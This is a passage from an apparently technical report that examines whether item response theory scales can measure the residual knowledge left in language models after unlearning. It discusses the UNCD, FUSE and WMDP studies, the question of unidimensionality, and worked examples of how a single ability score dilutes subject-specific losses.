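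The retained-share formula also works here, although the original model is now below the reference because the unwanted training harmed it. If we treat all the questions as equally difficult, the accuracies correspond to shares of 13% for negative preference optimization, 119% for the KL method and 153% for gradient ascent. A share above 100% means the model ended farther from the reference than it started. These figures measure damage to correct knowledge, because the scoring rule counts true answers as correct. To measure residual knowledge of the false facts, researchers would have to score the false answers as correct.

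*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) defines residual knowledge using a model's internal representations rather than its answers, as the information about the forget set that can still be identified in them. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this quantity rose with the success rate of adversarial attacks on unlearned models. A distance in θ could be zero even when a model's representations still contain this information.

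### Three sources of item difficulty

The meaning of θ also depends on where the item difficulties come from.

| Source of difficulty | A difficult item is one that | A high θ means that the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary models | few models answer correctly | knows more than most models |
| Checkpoints saved during unlearning | the model loses early | has lost little so far |
| Ratings of the question | demands advanced knowledge | can meet high demands |

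The answers used to calibrate the scale usually come from ordinary models. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, point out that the resulting abilities are on the scale of the population that supplied the answers. For the biology in WMDP, such a population is easy to find because many models have been trained on text about the subject. Ordinary models have not been trained on TOFU's invented authors, so their answers would mostly show how well they guess. Researchers would have to create a population, for instance by training models on the author profiles for different lengths of time. TOFU does, however, have a reference model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten, which WMDP lacks.

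Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during unlearning, have the advantage of resembling the models that researchers want to measure. But on a scale built from checkpoints, an item's difficulty reflects how fragile the fact is under one procedure. A fact that nearly every ordinary model knows could vanish in the first few steps, so an easy item on the ordinary scale would be a hard one on the checkpoint scale. If gradient ascent and negative preference optimization remove facts in different orders, a scale built from one method's checkpoints has no clear meaning for the other. Checkpoints from a single run are also nearly identical, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred separately trained models.

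Ratings avoid the need for a population. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions. To find a model's ability on one kind of demand, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

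No other model's answers affect this result. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast their approach with factor analysis, a way of extracting underlying abilities from a population's scores. One such analysis of language models had found three abilities and another only one.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues go further and describe their scales as ratio scales, on which 0 means no demand and level 6 is twice level 3. This is a strong claim for ratings that are only whole numbers from 0 to 5. They space the levels by a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below. The ratings were fairly consistent. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, five human raters averaged 0.83 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the ratings the humans agreed on after discussion.

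The existing rubrics would work poorly for unlearning. Only five cover knowledge, and one of those covers all of physics, chemistry and biology. Removing a few hundred facts about dangerous viruses might hardly change a model's level on that rubric. The rule of thumb gives no level to questions about invented authors. Researchers could write a narrower rubric for each forget set, but they would still have to check that the questions with high ratings are the ones models get wrong most often.

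### Ability depends on the chosen theory

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, raise a more basic objection. The ability θ is a parameter in a statistical model that someone chose, so two language models with the same accuracy can receive the same ability under one statistical model and different abilities under another. Suppose a test has ten items with difficulty b = 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. Two language models each score 50%, but the first gets four high-discrimination items and one low-discrimination item right, while the second gets one high-discrimination item and four low-discrimination items right. The Rasch model places both at θ = 0, while the two-parameter model places them at about 0.45 and −0.45.

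Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks and interpreted the results under four theories. Plain accuracy and item response theory produced mostly the same rankings. But when a Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks, item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. The other two theories replaced the single ability with a set of skills, an approach that *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) applies to unlearned models. One of these two gave models much higher scores for social reasoning than the other did, because it included a separate skill for world knowledge and could attribute some of the failures to that.

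The objection is more serious for residual knowledge than for a leaderboard, because the distances have to be right as well as the order. But it is no reason to go back to percentages, which also assume a theory. Using the Rasch model removes the disagreement in the ten-item example, but only by assuming that all the items discriminate equally well. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating an evaluation under other plausible theories and reporting where the results differ. For unlearning, this would mean computing the distance under both the Rasch and the two-parameter model. If the two models rank the unlearning methods differently, the data do not show which method left less knowledge.

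### The argument in five premises

The case for treating the distance as a measure of remaining knowledge has five premises.

1. One ability is enough to describe the models' answers about the forget set's subject. If unlearning removes some topics and spares others, a single θ blurs them together.
2. The items keep their difficulties after unlearning. Otherwise the three models are not on the same scale.
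3. Low scores reflect missing knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that a wrong choice can also come from a changed preference among the options or from a general collapse in the model's ability to write coherent text.
4. The questions reach what the model stores. This is hard to check fact by fact. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces a diagnostic for how accessible leftover knowledge is, but its predictions for individual facts were close to chance.
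5. The data allow a precise estimate. Residual knowledge is the difference between two abilities, so it carries the errors of both.

If all five conditions hold, θ(unlearned) − θ(reference) measures how much more the unlearned model knows than a model that never saw the forget set. If the scale is sound but low scores have causes other than missing knowledge, or the questions miss part of what the model stores, the distance measures only how differently the two models answer.

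## The nearest attempts so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have placed unlearned language models on a standard item response scale. The search for this report may have missed one, but it did find some closely related studies.

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) introduced UNCD, which tests models during and after unlearning but measures a profile of concepts instead of a single ability. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts knowledge of biology and chemistry on a standard scale, but only for ordinary commercial models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a scale to WMDP's biology questions.

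| Study | Test-takers | Questions | Estimate for each model | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* | 2 models and their unlearning checkpoints | about 34,000 on cyberattacks | mastery of each concept, in percent | find what unlearning left behind |
| Jin and colleagues | 12 commercial models | 3,773 on biology and chemistry | θ, with a guessing floor | compare how dangerous models are |
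| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 models | 1,273 from WMDP | θ, without a guessing floor | rank models with fewer questions |

In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure refusal and truthfulness, not hazardous knowledge, so the study is less relevant here. *Measure, Don't Optimize* and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* measure residual knowledge but do not use an item response scale.

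### UNCD: concepts instead of one ability

UNCD is about removing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The training data came from reports on real attacks, each scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 5 for technical detail about offensive methods. Reports that scored 5 became the forget set, and those that scored below 2 became the retain set.

The test, UNCD-Cyber, draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attack techniques into domains by the attacker's aim, such as reconnaissance (gathering information about a target). GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy questions, each on one technique, and 8,000 hard ones, which describe a realistic attack and involve about two techniques each. All the questions have four choices, and seven doctoral students reviewed them.

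The answers then go into a cognitive diagnosis model, a tool from education research that estimates how well a student has mastered each of several concepts. The model needs a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each concept. A cell contains 1 if the question tests that concept and 0 if not. A question about a fake email that steals a password might have a 1 under both "initial access" and "credential access" and a 0 under every other concept.

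The chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(f((θ − β) ⊙ Q))

Here θ lists the mastery of each concept, and β lists how much mastery the question demands for each. The model subtracts β from θ, then multiplies the result elementwise (⊙) by the question's row of the Q-matrix, which sets the untested concepts to zero. The function f, a neural network whose output can only rise as mastery rises, combines the remaining differences into one number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns that number into a probability.

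With only one concept and no f, this is the Rasch model. But because f comes from the data, a difference of 0.1 in mastery does not correspond to a fixed change in the odds of a correct answer, so the estimates have no unit like the logit.

The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Six used either gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a penalty for deviating from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The seventh was representation misdirection. The eighth, task vectors, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

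The test-takers, which UNCD calls students, are the original models and four checkpoints from each run, for a total of 33 per original model. UNCD adds synthetic students by randomly sampling each checkpoint's answers. This can help train a neural network, but it provides no new evidence about how models differ, because every synthetic student contains only answers that a real checkpoint already gave.

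Two diagnosis models estimated mastery from these answers. The neural cognitive diagnosis model (NCDM) used 5,000 questions. The inductive version (ICDM), which also uses links between similar students, needed about 2,500. As an alternative that needed less data, GPT-4o rated each concept "good", "fair" or "bad" from about 100 answers.

### What the profile adds to plain accuracy

Averaging mastery over all the concepts gives a single score that can be compared with the percentage of correct answers. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

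| Version of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Average mastery (NCDM) | Average mastery (ICDM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.0% | 57.3% | 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 16.8% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
| Negative preference optimization with retain-set training | 50.1% | 48.0% | 67.2% |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 56.3% | 53.9% | 68.1% |
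| Negative preference optimization with drift penalty | 57.4% | 48.8% | 66.0% |
| Representation misdirection | 58.7% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

Two of these accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing. Across the two original and sixteen unlearned models, average mastery correlates with accuracy at 0.93 for NCDM and 0.96 for ICDM, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o's ratings.

The text gives the first of these correlations, for NCDM, a p-value of 0.03, while the table lists 0.00 for it and 0.03 for GPT-4o's ratings. The conference version has the same mismatch. The table must be right about NCDM, since a correlation of 0.93 across 18 models has a p-value far below one in a million. Another table has a more serious error. For gradient ascent on Mistral-7B, it lists an average ICDM mastery of 3.67%, which is outside the listed confidence interval of 33.94% to 39.54%.

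The researchers take the high correlations as a sign that average mastery is a valid measure. But the correlations also mean that average mastery adds little information beyond accuracy, which alone accounts for 87% of its variation under NCDM and 92% under ICDM.

Where average mastery differs from accuracy, the two diagnosis models often also give different estimates of mastery. On Mistral-7B, task vectors and negative preference optimization with retain-set training both left accuracy at about 27%. For task vectors, average mastery is 28% under ICDM and 39% under NCDM. For negative preference optimization with retain-set training, it is 45% and 44%. For negative preference optimization alone, it is 4% and 21%. These differences make it hard to interpret either model's estimate as an amount of knowledge.

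The profile across domains is more useful than the average. Gradient ascent with retain-set training cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 16.8%, but the model was still proficient in "collection", the gathering of data from a compromised system. The same method reduced proficiency in "command-and-control", which covers communication with compromised machines, more than in other domains. Negative preference optimization with retain-set training left proficiency in "reconnaissance" largely intact.

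Two other runs, both with the drift penalty, had almost the same accuracy after unlearning, 56.3% for gradient ascent and 57.4% for negative preference optimization. But gradient ascent had mainly removed knowledge of "resource development", which includes obtaining the servers and accounts for an attack, while negative preference optimization had weakened several domains. A single θ would probably hide this difference too.

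A cognitive diagnosis model may not be needed to find such differences. About three quarters of the questions on attacks test a single technique, so a researcher could compute accuracy for each domain. The UNCD researchers do this for the knowledge that the language model should keep, because each of those questions tests only one concept. The diagnosis model should help most with the hard questions, where a wrong answer could come from a gap in either of two concepts. Comparing its profile with plain accuracy by domain would show how much it adds.

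The researchers also used the profile to guide a second round of unlearning. For four of the unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, they chose "privilege escalation", which means gaining higher access rights on a system, and prepared extra training data about it. For three versions of Mistral-7B, they chose "initial access". Proficiency in the chosen domains fell, and the models' other abilities declined slightly. This shows that the profile can be useful in practice, although choosing a domain by its plain accuracy might have worked as well.

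Like WMDP, UNCD has no never-trained reference, so some of the mastery it finds may be general computing knowledge.

### FUSE: a standard scale for commercial models

Jin and colleagues divide a model's dangerous capability into what it knows, how well it resists repeated attempts to make it help, and how harmful its answers are when it does help. They measure only the first with item response theory. Their item bank has 1,938 questions on biology and 1,835 on chemistry, from two scientific benchmarks and a set of Chinese college entrance questions. Twelve models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families answered every question.

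The scale uses the three-parameter model with discrimination fixed at 1 and the guessing floor at 0.25. Jin and colleagues fixed the discrimination because twelve models could not support 3,773 separate estimates. They also took a shortcut with the difficulties. If p is the share of the twelve models that answered an item correctly, its difficulty is

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

This is the three-parameter formula solved for b, with θ set to 0 and P set to p. An item that 9 of the 12 models got right has p = 0.75 and a difficulty of ln(0.25/0.50), or −0.69. The shortcut treats the twelve models as one model of average ability. When abilities differ widely, this makes hard items look easier and easy items look harder than they are.

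The formula fails when p is 0.25 or less, or exactly 1, so 0.251 and 0.999 were used instead. These replacements create large jumps in difficulty. An item that four models got right has a difficulty of 2.08, but one that three got right has a difficulty of 6.62. Similarly, the difficulty falls from −2.08 for eleven correct answers to −6.62 for twelve. With twelve models, the whole bank of 3,773 items has at most ten different difficulties, with none between 2.08 and 6.62 or between −2.08 and −6.62.

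With the item difficulties fixed, Jin and colleagues estimated each model's θ, counting an empty reply as wrong, and then shifted the scale so that the average was 0. The table gives half of the results.

| Model | Biology correct | Biology θ | Chemistry correct | Chemistry θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.6% | −2.05 | 44.0% | −4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | −1.77 | 67.2% | −0.45 |
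| Claude-Opus-4 | 78.2% | −0.29 | 75.7% | 0.56 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 78.4% | −0.37 | 78.6% | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 1.20 | 77.1% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 1.59 | 79.5% | 1.21 |

The largest gap is in chemistry, where GPT-3.5-Turbo is 5.3 logits below GPT-5.5. Its position at −4.09 appears to fall between −2.08 and −6.62, where there are no items. If so, the exact figure depends partly on the choice of 0.999 as the upper limit, since a lower limit would have moved the easiest items closer to the others. Unlearning research could have the same problem, because a successfully unlearned model would also be far below the average of an ordinary population.

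GPT-4o's results show how the scale handles tests of different difficulty. It scored about the same in both subjects, but its θ is 1.3 logits higher in chemistry, where the other models scored lower. Because the average θ of the twelve models is close to 0 in each subject, this difference shows only that GPT-4o is nearer to the average in chemistry, not that it knows more chemistry than biology.

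The checks are encouraging but limited. The standard errors are between 0.09 and 0.16 logits. They were calculated as if the item difficulties were known, but allowing for chance variation in the twelve-model pass rates typically added only 0.03 to 0.04 logits. Leaving one model at a time out of the calibration hardly changed the ranking. The researchers also describe how anchor items could link a future version of the bank to the current one, but they have tried this only on synthetic data. They note that none of this shows that θ measures what it is meant to outside this bank.

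As with UNCD, the single score closely tracks plain accuracy. The two rankings are identical in chemistry, and in biology they differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbouring models. Patel and colleagues found the same with GIM, where θ and the plain average correlate at about 0.986. They value the scale for other reasons, such as its standard errors and its ability to compare models that answered different questions.

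The spacing between models, which matters for residual knowledge, does change. In biology, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is 1.5 percentage points, or 0.39 logits, while the larger gap of 2.3 points between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o is only 0.29 logits.

### Why equal totals can give different abilities

Claude-Opus-4 has a higher θ in biology than Claude-Opus-4.8, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The difference of 0.08 logits is smaller than either model's standard error, so it is weak evidence of which model knows more. But this reversal could not happen under the Rasch model, where θ depends only on the number of correct answers and rises with it.

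Equal totals can give different estimates because the guessing floor reduces the weight of correct answers to hard questions. Jin and colleagues attribute the different estimates to differences in item difficulty, but that can't be the whole reason. Items in the Rasch model also differ in difficulty, yet equal totals on the same items give equal estimates.

Suppose a test has ten items with difficulty b = −2 and ten with b = 2. One model gets nine easy items and three hard ones right, while another gets seven easy and five hard. Both have 12 correct answers, so the Rasch model gives both an ability of 0.91. Adding a guessing floor of 0.25 lowers the first model's estimate to −0.21 and the second's to −1.43. The second model's extra correct answers on hard items could be lucky guesses, but a model with high ability would be unlikely to miss three easy items.

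After unlearning, this property could help by stopping a few lucky answers from looking like surviving knowledge. But it could mislead if a model has kept some difficult facts and lost easy ones, because the formula will then treat part of what the model kept as guesswork.

### Mostly prerequisite science

Few of the questions in FUSE's bank test hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues classify 3,469 of the 3,773 questions, or 92%, as prerequisite science, the general biology and chemistry that someone would need before learning anything dangerous. The other 304 concern specific hazards, 265 of them in chemistry.

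Ranking the models by accuracy on only the 304 hazard questions gives a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 against accuracy on the whole bank. Eleven of the twelve models score lower on the hazard questions, by up to 7.3 percentage points. Because the rankings are similar, general science knowledge seems to be a reasonable stand-in for hazard knowledge when comparing ordinary models.

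Unlearning is meant to break that link. GPT-5.5 answered 84.0% of all questions and 78.0% of the hazard questions correctly. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on every hazard question and changed nothing else, its total would fall by only about 4 points. In biology, where the bank has 39 hazard questions, the loss would be about 1 point. A θ based on the whole bank could then make unlearning look like a failure even though it had removed everything it was supposed to. Jin and colleagues did not study any of the twelve models as an unlearned model, so this problem did not arise for them.

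### A scale for WMDP's biology questions

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 29 language models on all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which unlearning researchers already use. Because they were measuring safety, they counted a correct answer as unsafe, so a high θ means a model knows little. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns the result into an ordinary knowledge scale.

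The aim was to use fewer questions. An adaptive test with 78 questions ranked models left out of the calibration much as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Choosing 78 questions at random gave 0.86, so the gain from adaptive selection was modest.

Discrimination varied more in WMDP's biology questions than in any of the five other benchmarks they studied, with a standard deviation equal to 97% of its mean. This counts against fixing it at 1 for hazard questions, as FUSE does. But 29 models are very few for estimating 1,273 discriminations, and some of the variation must be noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the same kind of model separately to two halves of their much larger population. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values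 raised this to 68%. They still rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks.

Anyone with the fitted item parameters could score a model on this scale before and after unlearning. The scale would be weakest at the bottom, because the two-parameter model has no guessing parameter. The item parameters also depend on the 29 models used to calibrate them, as Spagliardi and colleagues warn. WMDP has no reference model that never trained on the material to be unlearned, so the scale could measure the drop in a model's score but not how large that drop should have been.

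## Whether one ability is enough

FUSE and the scale for WMDP's biology questions both reduce a model's knowledge to a single θ, so both assume unidimensionality.

### Strict and essential unidimensionality

Junker (1993) calls a test strictly unidimensional if one variable θ meets two conditions. Success on one item must carry no information about success on another once θ is fixed, and the chance of answering any item correctly must never fall as θ rises. Real tests don't meet this standard. *unidim*, a paper on measuring how close tests come to it, notes that a test with more than three items can never be truly unidimensional. Two questions about the same virus, for example, usually share something beyond general knowledge of biology.

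Under the strict definition of unidimensionality, the answers of models at the same θ have zero covariance for every pair of items. The statistician William Stout proposed a weaker condition, called essential unidimensionality, which requires only that the average size of these covariances approach zero as the test gets longer. A test can then include a few related pairs, and the percentage of correct answers still converges on a model's position.

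This tolerance is convenient for a general exam but risky for measuring unlearning. A test with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs of items. If 100 of the items cover a subject that has its own ability, only 4,950 pairs, or 1%, lie within that subject. The average covariance over all pairs is then about a hundredth of the covariance within the subject. That average would not shrink to zero in a longer test with the same mix of items, but it is small enough to overlook.

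### How researchers count abilities

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between items or between whole benchmarks. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation the factor accounts for. Random answers also produce some fairly large eigenvalues, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis therefore generates many random tables the same size as the real data and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the eigenvalue of the same rank in nearly all of them, usually 95%.

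Researchers can also hide some of the answers, fit versions of the item response model with one, two or more abilities to the rest, and compare the probabilities that each version gives to the hidden answers. Extra abilities nearly always improve the fit to the visible answers, but they improve predictions of hidden ones only if they capture a real pattern. A common score is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the answer that occurred. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693.

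Researchers can also check whether items are still correlated after accounting for the main ability. DETECT groups test-takers by total score and computes the covariances between items within each group. According to *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, items that share a secondary ability have positive covariances, while items with different secondary abilities have negative ones. DETECT searches for the grouping of items that shows this pattern most clearly. *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* contrasts it with DIMTEST, which splits the items into two sets and checks whether answers to the items in one set still depend on each other among test-takers with the same score on the other set.

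Psychometricians often use a bifactor model to judge whether a test is unidimensional enough. In this model, a general factor affects every item and smaller factors affect groups of items. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* describes two statistics that summarize the model. Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variation that the factors explain, and omega-hierarchical is its share of the variation in total scores.

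### The evidence for one ability

Truong and colleagues' study of 172 language models is among the largest that supports a single ability. They fitted a Rasch model that gave each language model one ability for all 22 datasets, and they hid a fifth of the answers from it. The Rasch model predicted which hidden answers were correct with an average AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing at random would score 0.5 on average. Truong and colleagues concluded that one ability explains performance across the datasets well.

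A separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC to 0.87, so the single ability missed some real differences. The AUC is also weaker evidence about ability than it seems, because a simple rule that predicted each answer from the question's average success rate, regardless of which model was answering, already had much of the predictive power. One unusual model would also barely change the AUC. If one of the 172 models lost everything it knew about a subject that made up 1% of the questions, the loss would affect about one answer in 17,000.

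Studies of whole benchmarks also tend to find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional work. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis again supported one factor.

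Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that skill at predicting internet text, which all language models learn first, may dominate their results on almost any test. This is a plausible reason to expect one ability in ordinary models, but not after unlearning, which adds a new training objective for one part of the material.

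Not all the evidence for one ability is as strong as it looks. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 29 models 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. They report an omega-hierarchical of 0.998. But they computed it from a model that has only one factor, using

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

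where λ is the strength of each item's link to that factor. With this many items, the formula gives a value near 1 almost regardless of the data. If every λ were only 0.3, it would still give 0.98. The comparison of leftover correlations is more informative. They averaged −0.462 for items from the same subject and −0.466 for items from different subjects, so the subject labels explained almost nothing. With 29 models, though, a modest subject ability could easily go unnoticed.

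The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as language understanding into narrower skills, including understanding long documents.

Two standard ways of choosing the number of factors gave different results on Zhu's data. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark modestly better than one did when Zhu used linear methods, which fitted best. One factor predicted better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. Evidently, smaller differences can matter for prediction even when one factor is dominant.

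### The evidence for several abilities

The safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is a clear case against using a single ability. Its eight benchmarks contain 5,067 usable items. Five test whether models refuse harmful requests, one tests whether they refuse harmless requests too often, one concerns harm in medical contexts, and one tests truthfulness. The researchers fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on these estimates for the 134 language models with a valid score on every item.

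One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another only two, so the researchers conclude firmly only that there are at least two.

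The main analysis assumes that each item depends on only one ability. They also checked this by fitting models with one to four abilities directly to the item answers and testing them on language models left out of the fitting. A second ability improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by a further 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286.

These percentages don't carry over to factual knowledge, because a model can know how to make a poison and refuse to explain it. The refusal benchmarks also involve a trade-off. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tended to do badly on the test of excessive refusal, with a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77. Knowledge tests lack this trade-off, since learning more chemistry doesn't make a model worse at biology. Still, the study shows that tests grouped under one label can measure several things, particularly when developers can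 adjust those things separately.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found the same problem inside one benchmark, using the answers of 81 language models to 398 HarmBench items. The best one-ability model had a log loss of 0.322 on hidden answers. Separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the log loss to 0.258, which means the typical probability given to the actual answer rose from 72% to 77%.

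The copyright items are the closest of these to unlearning. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a protected song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, and only partly on its tendency to refuse. The copyright ability correlated less with the abilities for direct requests (0.45) and requests in context (0.60) than those two did with each other (0.79). Even without the copyright items, two abilities predicted hidden answers better than one, with a log loss of 0.278 against 0.293.

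*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, uses a multidimensional item response model, which estimates several abilities for each language model. It was fitted to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks covering reasoning and safety. The questions weren't labelled by what they were meant to measure, but the fit still produced two main abilities, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. The fitted model predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a rule based on each language model's average score on the benchmark. The average score was slightly better for ranking language models.

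Some benchmarks measure something other than their label suggests. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at only −0.06 with safety. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful requests were related to safety, while scores on harmless ones were related more to reasoning. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 warns that the two abilities depend on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten come from a safety suite, so these were unsurprisingly the two main abilities. The analysis would probably not have found a separate ability for virology even if one existed.

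### Differences that follow the answer key

A latent-space item response model (LSIRM) looks for differences between models without first deciding which abilities exist. It places every language model and every item on a map, and adds the distance between them to the Rasch model:

logit(P) = θ + β − distance

Here β is the item's easiness, the opposite of its difficulty. Among language models with the same θ, the ones closer to an item are more likely to answer it correctly. Items that favour the same models end up near each other.

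*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a map for 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The total number of correct answers differed by 14 between a version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong.

That figure alone does not rule out a single ability. Both models answered about 56% of the questions correctly. If all the questions were equally difficult and each model's successes were independent, they would disagree on about 2,830 questions. Better evidence comes from predictions in a separate group of 100 models. Luo and colleagues first allowed each model to be better or worse at each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map then lowered the log loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332.

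Part of the original map had little to do with knowledge. Questions in the same task often clustered by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". In a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model had the opposite results. A second ability found in an unlearned model's answers could therefore be related to the subject or just be a preference for certain answers, and researchers need to check which.

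### Why a good fit on ordinary models is not enough

Most of these studies describe how ordinary models differ from one another. Models with more training, better data or more parameters tend to do better in chemistry, history and programming together. Zhu found that release date accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%, so part of what looks like a single ability is the general progress of the field.

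Unlearning is meant to lower a model's ability in one subject alone. If virology and general biology correlated perfectly among ordinary models, no test on those models could find a second ability. The two could still be separate inside a model, and changing one might not change the other. A one-ability IRT model can therefore fit thousands of ordinary language models very well and still give a misleading θ for an unlearned one.

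A worked example shows how misleading. Take 1,000 Rasch items with difficulty b = 0 and a model at θ = 1. It should get 73.1% of them right. Unlearning then lowers its ability by 3 logits, to −2, on the 100 items about the target subject, and leaves the other 900 as they were. The model should now get 11.9% of the target items right, and its expected score on the whole test is

0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 11.9% = 67.0%

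On a one-ability scale, this score corresponds to θ = ln(0.670/0.330), or 0.71. The estimate has fallen by 0.29 logits, about a tenth of the real loss. The next table shows the same calculation for other shares of target items.

| Target items in the test | Expected score | Estimated θ | Apparent loss (true loss: 3 logits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 67.0% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
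| 25% | 57.8% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| 100% | 11.9% | −2.00 | 3.00 |

A longer test would not help, because the standard error with 1,000 items is already only about 0.07 logits. The estimate of 0.71 is precise, but it does not match the model's ability on either part of the test. A model whose ability fell by 0.29 logits on every item would get the same estimate, yet it would answer 67% of the target questions correctly, compared with 12% for the model that lost only the target subject.

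Dilution shrinks both of the distances in the retained share, but not by the same proportion, so it still distorts the share. Suppose the original model is at 1 on all items, the never-trained reference is at −2 on the target items and at 1 on the rest, and a weak unlearning method lowers the original model only to 0 on the target items. The true retained share is 2/3, or 67%. On the diluted scale, the original model is at 1.00, the unlearned one at 0.89 and the reference at 0.71, which gives a retained share of 61%.

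But this agreement holds only if the method does no damage elsewhere. If it lowers the model's ability on the other 900 items by 0.2 logits, the model's overall estimate falls to 0.713, almost the same as the reference's 0.708. The retained share drops to about 2%, although the model still has two thirds of its advantage on the target subject. Mild general damage, a common side effect of unlearning, would therefore look like nearly complete forgetting.

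### How general reasoning raises scores on the target questions

Removing the unrelated questions does not solve everything, because general reasoning also helps a model answer questions about a subject it has forgotten.

BenchMIRT suggests that this link is strong for WMDP, where scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. The correlation is negative because Ai2 scores the benchmark in reverse, so that a high score means a lack of dangerous knowledge. General reasoning therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variation in WMDP scores among ordinary models. The correlation doesn't show whether better reasoners work out more of the answers or have learned more facts because they had more training.

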